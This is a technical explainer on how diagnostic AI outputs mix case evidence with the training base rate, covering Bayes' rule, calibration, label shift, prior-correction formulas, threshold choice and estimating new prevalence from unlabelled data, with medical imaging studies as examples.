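# Telling case evidence from training base rates in model outputs when prevalence changes

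## How a prediction combines case evidence with a base rate

A diagnostic model takes information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or blood results, and returns a probability that the patient has a certain disease. That probability depends on both what the case shows and how common the disease was among the patients in the training data. Statisticians call the share of a population that belongs to a class its base rate, and doctors usually call it prevalence. The share in the training data (the training base rate, or training prior) still affects predictions after a hospital installs the model, even if the disease is much rarer there. The user cannot tell from the probability alone how much the evidence from the case contributed.

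Such mismatches are common. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that disease rates change with the seasons, public health measures and clinical practice. Rates also differ between hospitals. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early cancer of the oesophagus, says that common ways of building models neglect the problem. A change in prevalence affects recalibration (adjusting a model's output probabilities without retraining it), the rule that turns a probability into a decision, and measurements of the model's performance.

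### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate sets the prior odds, which are the odds of disease before anyone sees the test result. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of a given test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. Neither probability depends on how many people in the population are ill, so the ratio does not change with prevalence. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains that a ratio can also apply to one specific test value or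 a range of values. This is the version that matters for a model, since every scan has its own ratio.

Suppose two hospitals use a scan with a likelihood ratio of 8. Of the patients scanned, 30% are ill at one hospital and 2% at the other.

| | 30% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 8 |
| Posterior odds | 3.43 | 0.163 |
| Posterior probability | 77% | 14% |

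Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose 40% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have a scan like this. Among 1,000 patients at the second hospital, 8 of the 20 ill and 49 of the 980 healthy have such a scan, so 8 of the 57 patients with it, or 14%, are ill. A model trained at the first hospital would still output 77% at the second.

Published figures for AI tests fit the same arithmetic. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a meta-analysis of AI microscopy for a parasitic worm, reports a pooled likelihood ratio of 7.6 for a positive result, which raises a patient's probability of infection from 20% to about 66%. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* uses a ratio of 3.85 for an AI that checks electrocardiograms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In a population where 8.4% have the condition, 1,000 tests produce 66 true positives and 188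 false positives, so about 26% of the positive results are correct.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove this for the true class probability and conclude that exchanging one base rate for another adds the same constant to the log-odds of every case. Between the two hospitals above, the constant is −3.04. A model's output splits this way only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Subtracting the log prior odds from a badly fitted model's log-odds leaves a number that need not be a log likelihood ratio.

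The division between prior and evidence depends on the population one starts with. In an example from *Likelihood ratios*, about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have a common form of glaucoma. That figure is the right prior for a patient of that age who has just arrived at a general eye clinic. After the doctor takes a history and examines the patient, the probability updated with those findings becomes the prior for the next test. A patient's age, ward or hospital can likewise be treated either as evidence or as part of the description of the population whose base rate applies. This choice is harmless as long as the relation between ward and disease stays the same, but not when the model is moved to a new setting.

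### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

The basic tool for tests with a yes-or-no result is a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) presents one from a study of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was positive if the density of PSA, a protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer, reached a cutoff, and the biopsy determined each man's true class.

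| | Cancer | No significant cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 489 | 1,400 |
| Test negative | 10 | 263 |

Sensitivity is the share of men with the disease whom the test flags, here 489 of 499, or 98%. Specificity is the share of healthy men whom it clears, here 263 of 1,663, or 16%. Each uses only one column of the table, so recruiting more healthy men of the same sort would change neither. The share of positives that are real would fall, because it uses both columns.

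These figures also show that a positive result from a highly sensitive test can be weak evidence. Dividing the 98% sensitivity by the 84% of healthy men who also tested positive gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.16. In this group, 23% of the men had significant cancer, and a positive test raised the probability only to 26%, so nearly all of that 26% comes from the base rate. A negative test was much stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 4%.

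Most models return a graded score, and researchers usually summarise its performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

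A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so among patients given a 10% prediction, 10 in 100 have the disease. A logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds gives a calibration intercept, which should be 0, and a calibration slope, which should be 1. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) interpret a negative intercept as overestimation and a slope below 1 as a sign that the predictions are too extreme. If only the base rate changes for a calibrated model, the slope stays at 1 and the intercept equals the constant from Bayes' rule, which is −3.04 for the model that moved between the two hospitals.

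A model can rank cases well and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The same 2019 article cites a comparison of two British models of cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other model, which was well calibrated.

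### Label shift and covariate shift

Write X for what the model receives and Y for whether the patient has the disease. Label shift, also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift, means that the class frequencies change while the cases within each class look as before:

P_new(Y) ≠ P_train(Y), but P_new(X | Y) = P_train(X | Y)

Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, for example through new scanners, while the probability of disease given the input stays the same:

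P_new(X) ≠ P_train(X), but P_new(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X)

Some medical papers use "covariate shift" more loosely, for any change in the character of the images. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, distinguish covariate shift from label shift using a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In a pneumonia epidemic, more of the coughing patients have pneumonia, so P(Y | X) rises and covariate shift is the wrong description. Pneumonia still makes people cough about as often as before, so label shift may be the right one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both can hold at once if the input fully determines the label; in diagnosis, it rarely does.

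Label shift is plausible in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The way pneumonia clouds a lung does not depend on how many other people have it, so the number of ill patients can change while the appearance of the illness stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes testing whether a task has this structure by asking if the label would have been different had someone digitally edited the image first. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would stay the same, but a label of "suspicious" that a dermatologist assigned by eye would change. In the dermatologist's case the image causes the label, so the argument for label shift no longer applies. Labels from radiology reports fall in between, because the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests. The plausibility of label shift therefore depends on how the developers got their labels,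 as well as on how the disease produces its symptoms.

Developers also produce label shift on purpose when they over-represent a rare class in the training set. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), this causes label shift even more often than real changes in prevalence do. The label shift assumption is most likely to hold in this case, provided that developers selected cases by diagnosis alone.

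P(X | Y), the distribution of findings given disease status, can change even when the disease causes the symptoms. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift, as when tumours look different on another scanner or in another demographic group. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) states that a symptom can no longer be used to detect a disease if a shift alters how the disease produces it. A referral hospital may have a higher proportion of patients with the disease and more severe cases, which changes both the base rate and P(X | Y).

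### Why AUC stays the same when the base rate changes

Guéneau and colleagues state, as part of the same result, that adding one constant to everyone's log-odds does not change their order. Since AUC depends only on that order, a model with the wrong base rate has exactly the AUC it would have with the right one. Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

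When the patients change instead of the model's numbers, van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that under label shift, sensitivity and specificity at every threshold stay the same, as does the AUC, while calibration changes. For prognostic models that predict a future outcome from its causes, he finds the reverse pattern. He tested this on a registry of cardiovascular models. As he expected, the AUC of diagnostic models varied less between the original study and later external validations (tests at sites that supplied none of the training data), and the variance for prognostic models was about eight times as large. However, only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and he acknowledges that many diagnostic models use inputs like age, which precede the disease and are not symptoms of it. He also cites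 reviews in which sensitivity and specificity do vary with prevalence.

The result holds within one population, but not when the two hospitals from the earlier example are pooled. A patient at the 2% hospital whose scan has a likelihood ratio of 8 has a predicted probability of 14%, while a patient at the 30% hospital whose scan is uninformative stays at 30% and ranks higher. Both probabilities are correct, but a model can now get a good AUC on the pooled data by recognising the hospital.

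### Three ways a base rate can drive an output

In the simplest case, every likelihood ratio is correct but the base rate is outdated. Every log-odds is then off by the same amount, and a patient whose predicted probability should be 14% can get 77%. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance before the laboratory culture is ready, acknowledges that the tool will have this error at new hospitals because the training prevalence is "baked into every calibrated output".

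A model can also use the base rate of the patient's hospital or group in place of evidence about the patient. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) examined models that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the image. In the training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of those without it did not, so the odds of pneumothorax were nine times as high when a drain was present. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, but only 0.23, much worse than guessing, on those where they did not. Kina and Petersen argue that the network had learned separate disease priors for images with and without a drain. Markers of the hospital can have the same effect. Recalibrating both groups to a common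 prevalence raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73, which means that the network had retained some evidence about the lung itself. The test split held only 100 images. The correction also requires knowing which patients have a drain, because the error has opposite signs in the two groups and no single constant could correct both.

Finally, a model may ignore the case altogether. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the "climatological forecast" from meteorology, which assigns the same score to every input. At the hospital where 2% are ill, a model that always answers 2% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Correcting its base rate only changes the number it gives for everyone. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark outside medicine for classifying the risk of mass shootings, reports what looks like such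 a failure. On one data source, the classifiers never found a case in the highest risk class, even after the researchers inserted the true class frequencies. The paper attributes this to outputs that carried no evidence to reweight. That may well be right, but a count of top-ranked classes is weak evidence for it, because a class can come second every time and still have a probability that varies with the case.

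Calibration and AUC detect different problems. An outdated base rate makes a model poorly calibrated but doesn't change its AUC. A constant forecast can pass a calibration check even though its AUC is 0.5. A model that relies on the drain can do well on both metrics if the test data contain drains in the same proportions as the training data. To measure how well the model uses evidence from the lungs themselves, evaluators need to compute AUC separately for patients with and without a drain.

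A model can legitimately use a base rate. Without one, it would in effect assume 50% and give the scan with a likelihood ratio of 8 a probability of 89% at both hospitals, although six out of seven such patients at the second hospital are healthy. A low output can still reflect the scan, which raised the patient's probability from 2% to 14% at that hospital. To judge the output, one needs to know whether the base rate is right for these patients and whether the case evidence can change the output.

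### Three views of the problem

According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Bayes' rule is enough to correct probabilities that rely on an outdated base rate, with no need for a new model. *ARMD-Predict* has a web application that makes this correction for any hospital that enters its own resistance rate. Its developers state that the likelihood ratios must be stable from site to site for this to work.

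People who worry about shortcuts doubt that this condition holds. If the model has learned where disease is common from cues such as the drain or the hospital marker, the correction treats those cues as case evidence, and changing the overall base rate doesn't remove their effect.

A more sceptical view is that only local outcomes, meaning the confirmed diagnoses of patients at the hospital that uses the model, should be trusted. In their 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues call for continued monitoring in local settings. They describe a model of coronary artery disease that was developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and applied in Innsbruck, where 44% did. If only the base rate had changed, a calibrated model would have underestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of about +0.56 and a slope of 1. The actual intercept was −1.04 and the slope was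 0.63. The model overestimated risk, so a correction for prevalence alone would have raised predictions that were already too high.

The views differ on whether prevalence tends to change by itself or brings other changes with it, and on what one can learn without confirmed diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases, assuming label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* acknowledges such methods but maintains that detecting label shift takes true labels from before and after deployment. Anyone who suspects that a model has learned the site also has to show it, for instance by removing the evidence from the input and checking whether the output changes, though what such an experiment proves is less obvious than it sounds.

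## The view that an outdated base rate can simply be replaced

If only the class frequencies have changed, a hospital that knows its own base rate can correct a calibrated model's outputs with simple arithmetic, without access to the model's internals.

### The replacement formula

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the correction for any number of classes. They have in mind models trained on studies that recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Such a model starts from a base rate of 50%, which is rarely right outside the study.

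Write π_old(k) for the training base rate of class k and π_new(k) for its base rate at the new hospital. Rearranging Bayes' rule for the training population gives

P(x | k) = P_old(k | x) × P_old(x) / π_old(k)

The same equation holds at the new hospital, with "new" in place of "old". Under label shift, the left-hand side has the same value in both places. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

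P_new(k | x) = [P_old(x) / P_new(x)] × [π_new(k) / π_old(k)] × P_old(k | x)

Nobody knows the first bracket, which compares how often such an image turns up in the two populations. But it is the same for every class, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it cancels:

P_new(k | x) = w_k P_old(k | x) / Σ_j w_j P_old(j | x), where w_k = π_new(k) / π_old(k)

The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio w_k of its new base rate to its old one, then divides by the sum of the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reaches the same result and notes that one can estimate these ratios directly, without first estimating the new base rates.

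In the example of the two hospitals, the model's output was 77% for disease and 23% for no disease. The ratio of the new base rate to the training base rate is 0.02/0.30, or 0.067, for disease and 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, for no disease. Multiplying the unrounded outputs by these ratios gives 0.052 and 0.316. The corrected probability of disease is 0.052 divided by the sum of the two, or 14%.

With more classes, the correction can also change which diagnosis is most probable. Suppose developers train a chest X-ray model on equal numbers of normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis images, and a clinic uses it where the true shares are 90%, 8% and 2%.

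| | Normal | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output for one image | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| New base rate / old base rate | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| Corrected probability | 79.6% | 17.7% | 2.7% |

If the outputs are left uncorrected, their average no longer matches the prevalence. Kina and Petersen note that a calibrated model's average prediction must equal the prevalence, so a model cannot stay calibrated when prevalence changes. In the two-hospital example, 40% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones had a scan with a likelihood ratio of 8. The model from the first hospital gives these patients 77% and everyone else 21%, which averages 30%, the prevalence there. At the second hospital the same two outputs average 24.5%, although only 2% of the patients are ill. The corrected values, 14% and 1.3%, average 2%.

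Saerens and colleagues tried the formula on three small medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data in which one class made up only 20%. Correcting the outputs with the true base rates raised the share of correct classifications from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. But always naming the more common class would have been right 80% of the time, and on two of the three datasets the corrected networks did slightly worse than that. Exact probabilities with exact base rates cannot do worse on average than a constant answer, so the shortfall must come from errors in the networks' own probabilities. Such errors are unsurprising after only 100 training cases, and the formula does not remove them because it corrects only the base rate.

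### What happens to the decision threshold

A probability leads to a decision once someone compares it with a threshold. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, derives the best threshold from the costs of the two possible errors:

flag the patient if P(disease | x) > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. This threshold does not depend on the base rate, because a correct probability already includes it. A hospital that corrects its model's outputs can therefore keep its threshold if the harms of the two errors have not changed.

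The base rate comes back if one states the rule in terms of the evidence alone:

flag the patient if likelihood ratio > (C_false alarm / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

With the same costs, the likelihood ratio must exceed 0.26 to justify a flag at the hospital where 30% of patients are ill, and 5.4 at the one where 2% are. A scan with a ratio of 8 justifies a flag at both. An uninformative scan, with a ratio of 1, justifies one only at the first hospital, where every patient starts out above the 10% threshold. The second hospital would be wrong to keep both the model's old outputs and the old threshold, but it could keep the outputs and raise the threshold from 10% to 70%, which leads to exactly the same decisions as correcting the outputs.

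Costs and base rates are interchangeable in this rule, so halving the odds of disease has the same effect as halving the cost of a miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem that uses this link. Developers can use the theorem to work out how to change the proportion of negative examples in the training set so that an ordinary learning method produces cost-optimal decisions. The same paper expresses doubt that rebalancing makes much difference to the classifiers that standard methods produce.

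Many developers choose a threshold by testing a range of values on their own data and keeping the one with the best score, rather than deriving it from theory. If that score depends on prevalence, so does the chosen threshold, but this can't be seen from the threshold's value alone.

### Accuracy, F1 and expected cost

Several common metrics depend on prevalence. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. The table gives both for a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where a miss is again nine times as bad as a false alarm.

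| | 30% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 70% | 98% |
| PPV | 79% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Expected cost per patient | 0.34 | 0.116 |
| Expected cost of the best constant decision | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The detector is the same across the columns, but its F1 falls by more than two thirds, and its accuracy drops from well above that of a constant answer to well below it.

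*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested a model that recommends some thyroid nodules for needle biopsy. About 71% of the test images showed malignant nodules. At an assumed prevalence of 70%, 95% of the nodules the model recommends for biopsy would be malignant, but at 5% prevalence, only 29% would be. The share of its "no biopsy" suggestions that are correct would rise only slightly, from 97.9% to just under 100%. The paper warns that these figures do not show how the model would perform in a clinic that sees a different kind of case.

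The last two rows of the table use expected cost, which is the average cost of a model's decisions:

expected cost = Σ_k π(k) Σ_j c(k, j) R(k, j)

Here c(k, j) is the cost of decision j for a patient of class k, and R(k, j) is the share of class-k patients for whom the model leads to that decision. Ferrer recommends this metric because the base rates π(k) are separate from its other terms. An evaluator can measure the R values on the available labelled data, then use the base rates of the hospital that plans to use the model to calculate the cost there, without discarding or duplicating any cases. This works under label shift, since the R values are then the same in both places.

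Ferrer also divides the expected cost by that of the best constant decision. A ratio above 1 means the hospital would do better to ignore the model. For the detector in the table, the ratio is 0.49 at the first hospital and 0.64 at the second. If misses and false alarms had equal costs, the ratio at the second hospital would be 5, and it would be better to call everyone healthy.

She objects to F1 because a change in prevalence alters the weight of each kind of error, so comparing F1 across two datasets is like comparing two different metrics. Between two systems with the same cost, F1 is also higher for the one that flags more patients, whether or not the extra flags are right. But PPV and F1 can be updated for a new base rate just as expected cost can, and the values above were calculated that way from the same sensitivity and specificity. The stronger argument for expected cost is that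 its best threshold can be calculated from theory, while F1 requires a new search each time the base rate changes.

### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, using 30 public classification tasks that covered X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs, and endoscope and microscope images. The datasets ranged from 1,200 to 121,583 images and from two to eight classes. For each task, they trained the same kind of network, showing it each class equally often. They then drew test sets with an imbalance ratio (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) between 1 and 10. In a two-class task, a ratio of 10 means that the rarer class makes up 9% of the cases.

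They compared two ways of recalibrating. Temperature scaling, probably the most popular method, divides the network's raw class scores by one number, t, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by t. It can make predictions more or less extreme, but it can't shift them all in one direction. A case that a balanced network puts at 50% has log-odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever t is, although the right answer at a ratio of 10 is 9%. What Godau and colleagues call affine scaling adds a bias term for each class:

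new score for class k = old score / t + b_k

They fit t and the bias terms on labelled development data, weighting each case by w_k, the ratio from the replacement formula, so that the weighted data have the new base rates. If the network is already calibrated on the development data, the best fit is t = 1 and b_k = log w_k, which is the replacement formula.

Most networks are not calibrated after training, so t is still needed. Suppose a network trained on equal classes doubles every log-odds. A likelihood ratio of 8 then becomes 64, and at a base rate of 2% the replacement formula gives 57% instead of the correct 14%.

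The calibration error of the uncorrected networks grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent the increase. Only affine scaling with the weights kept the error close to zero up to a ratio of 10. The result held when the team added random errors to the supplied base rates.

Recalibration also improved decisions. On the 24 two-class tasks, choosing the more probable class after recalibration reduced the expected cost by an average of 25% compared with choosing it without recalibration. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new base rates. Godau and colleagues gave every error the same cost, so the 25% is a reduction in the error rate. When a disease is the rarer class, a correction under equal costs reduces errors mainly by flagging fewer people. A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would therefore have to calculate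 its own figure.

Scores from the development data were also poor guides to scores after the shift. These are the largest differences that the team found at a ratio of 10, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score:

| | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The Matthews coefficient measures the correlation between decisions and true classes. Accuracy became less predictable after recalibration, as it would for a two-class model with no evidence at all. Such a model scores 50% when the classes are equal. Once it has the right base rates, it scores 91% by always choosing the more common class, a difference of 41 percentage points. Expected cost, computed with the new base rates, stayed close to its predicted value throughout.

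Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from January 2020 to early March 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, which the team takes to mean that they picked the class with the highest score. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also reports that the new base rates can be estimated accurately from data, and it revises the workflow to use such estimates.

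In the 2023 experiments, the team produced every shift by removing images from a held-out part of the same dataset. The remaining images of each class looked the same as before, so label shift held by construction. The experiments show how much damage an outdated base rate does and that the theory works with real, imperfect networks. They don't show whether images within each class also stay the same when prevalence changes between hospitals, and Godau and colleagues call validation on data from the new site indispensable.

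### The RARE25 challenge

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that follows long-term acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine patients who have the condition with an endoscope. Far fewer than 1% of these patients develop cancer in a given year, so nearly all the images show no early cancer (neoplasia). *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* describes the RARE25 challenge, in which 11 teams built systems to find the images that do.

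The organisers tested the systems on 26,408 images, 12% of which showed neoplasia. They also drew 1,000 resampled versions of this set with one neoplasia image for every 100 others, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. The main metric was the PPV at the threshold where a system finds 90% of the neoplasia.

The winning system had an AUC of 0.920 and a PPV of 32% on the full test set, or about two false alarms for each real finding. At a prevalence of one in 100, its median PPV was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each real finding, and no team reached 4%.

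Bayes' rule accounts for nearly all of this fall. A PPV of 32% on the full test set implies that a flag from the winning system has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which gives a PPV of 3.3% at odds of one to 100. To keep a PPV of 32% at those odds, the system would have to flag about 2% of the images without neoplasia, but it flags about 27%. Replacing the base rate corrects the probabilities but does not improve the system's ability to distinguish images with neoplasia from those without.

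The winners came from the same division of the German Cancer Research Center as Godau and colleagues, and they used affine scaling to adjust their outputs for a ratio of one to 100. Only one other team explicitly calibrated its outputs. Recalibration doesn't explain the win, though, because the PPV at a fixed sensitivity depends only on the order of the scores, which affine scaling of a two-class output doesn't change. The winners' ensemble of 40 models and pretraining on millions of endoscopy images are more likely reasons.

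The runner-up's results suggest that more than prevalence changed between training and testing. Its AUC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images and fell to 0.771 on a separate development set, a drop that a new base rate cannot cause. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, while the organisers' validation and test images came from 12 centres.

### A threshold that did not carry over

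Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a difference between training and test data that already existed in the dataset rather than one created by resampling. They used a common set of children's chest X-rays, in whose official test set 62.5% of the images show pneumonia. Thresholds chosen on images held back from the training pool gave a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.787 on the test set, while the best possible threshold would have given 0.870. Temperature scaling hardly improved calibration, and it increased the calibration error in 9 of 26 runs.

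Vangala and colleagues then moved the threshold until the share of flagged images matched an assumed base rate for the test set. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.863, which closed 92% of the gap. This can't strictly be a success for base-rate correction, because neither balanced accuracy nor the criterion used to choose the original threshold depends on prevalence. If only the base rate had differed, the original threshold would have worked as well on the test set, apart from sampling noise, so the images within each class must have differed too. They found direct evidence of this when a simple classifier could tell normal X-rays in the test set from those in the training pool with an AUC of 0.898.

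Matching the share of flagged cases can compensate for score drift from any cause, which is probably why it worked here. The replacement formula is exact only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Both methods also require the new base rate, and Vangala and colleagues decline to recommend theirs as a general rule because a credible figure may not be available.

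## Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled cases

The replacement formula requires the new hospital's base rate, which may be unknown when the hospital starts using the model because confirmed diagnoses can take months. But the model produces outputs for new patients from the first day, and under label shift these can be enough to estimate the base rate. Machine-learning researchers call this task quantification.

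### From the share of positive results to prevalence

The simplest estimate is the share of patients whom the model flags, but that share includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If π is the prevalence, then

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 24% of a hospital's patients. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.14/0.70, or 20%. At that prevalence, among 1,000 patients, the model would flag 160 of the 200 ill and 80 of the 800 healthy, a total of 240, or 24%.

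The raw count is only four percentage points too high here, but the error grows as the disease becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, the same model flags 11.4% of patients, nearly six times as many as are ill. Counting can also underestimate prevalence. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and they suspect that the true rate is higher still, because a model trained at such a low base rate underestimates the probability of pneumonia when the image is unclear. If the model has a sensitivity of 40% and a false alarm rate of 0.06%, it would flag 0.1% of patients in August, and flagging 5% in January would imply a prevalence of about 12%.

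Any error in the share of positives is divided by the formula's denominator. For the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the denominator is 0.7, so an error of one point in the share of positives becomes an error of 1.4 points in the prevalence. For a weak classifier with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the denominator is 0.1, and the same one-point error becomes ten points. High sensitivity alone does not help, since the PSA test described earlier has a sensitivity of 98% but a specificity of 16%, which gives a denominator of 0.14.

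In a random sample of 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, the share classified as positive has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the better model and 1.6 for the weak one. The resulting prevalence estimates have standard errors of 1.9 and 16 points, so the weak model would need about 67 times as many patients to be as precise as the better one.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Suppose the developers measured the specificity of 90% on 200 healthy patients and the true value is 88%, an ordinary sampling error for a group of that size. At a prevalence of 2%, the model would flag 13.4% of patients, and the formula would give an estimated prevalence of 4.8%. Adding more unlabelled patients would not reduce this error. The same bias arises if sensitivity or specificity differs at the new hospital, although the label shift assumption rules out such a difference.

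Epidemiologists derived this estimator for surveys that use an imperfect screening test. Buck and Gart published a model of this kind in 1966, and the formula is now usually named after Rogan and Gladen, who described it in 1978. Lipton and colleagues learned of the 1966 work only after submitting their own paper.

### Black box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extend the estimator to any number of classes. They call it black box shift estimation because it needs only a model's predictions, which may be biased or badly calibrated. It rests on three assumptions:

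- Label shift holds.
- Every class that occurs at the new hospital also occurs in the training data.
- The model's confusion matrix is invertible, which means that no class's pattern of predictions is a combination of the other classes' patterns. With two classes, this only requires that sensitivity and specificity do not add up to exactly 100%.

Write ŷ for the class that the model predicts. The prediction depends on the true class only through the image, and images within each class look as before, so the model confuses the classes at the same rates as before:

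P_new(ŷ = i | Y = j) = P_train(ŷ = i | Y = j)

Adding up over the true classes gives the share of patients at the new hospital for whom the model predicts class i:

P_new(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_train(ŷ = i | Y = j) π_new(j) = Σ_j P_train(ŷ = i, Y = j) w_j

Here w_j is the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, as in the replacement formula. There is one such equation for each predicted class. In matrix form they are

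μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ

The vector μ gives the share of unlabelled patients the model assigns to each class. C is the confusion matrix, with each cell expressed as a share of all cases. It comes from labelled cases from the old population that were held out from training, since a model makes fewer mistakes on the cases used to train it.

The clinic from the earlier example, which uses a chest X-ray model trained on equal numbers of normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis images, shows the effect. Suppose the model confuses the classes at these rates:

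| | Truly normal | Truly pneumonia | Truly tuberculosis | Share of predictions at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted normal | 90% | 10% | 5% | 81.9% |
| Predicted pneumonia | 7% | 75% | 25% | 12.8% |
| Predicted tuberculosis | 3% | 15% | 70% | 5.3% |

Counting predictions would suggest that 5.3% of the patients have tuberculosis. Solving the three equations gives ratios of 2.7, 0.24 and 0.06, which correspond to the clinic's true shares of 90%, 8% and 2%.

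With real samples the solution is only approximate, and the ratio for a rare class can even be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. They prove that, with high probability and enough labelled cases,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, n the number of labelled cases, m the number of unlabelled ones, k the number of classes and c a constant. The term σ is the smallest singular value of C and measures how well the model separates the classes that it confuses most. For two equally common classes and a model with equal sensitivity and specificity, σ is half the denominator of the two-class formula. It is 0.05 for the weak classifier, and the bound divides by its square.

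The bound has one sampling term for the unlabelled cases and one for the labelled cases, so even with a million unlabelled scans, the accuracy of a hospital's estimate still depends on the number of labelled cases used to estimate C. The labelled term also grows with the size of the shift, so it is large for a class that made up 1% of the training data and 20% of the new patients, a ratio of 20. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers who can choose their training cases, but cannot predict the new base rates, to collect equal numbers from each class.

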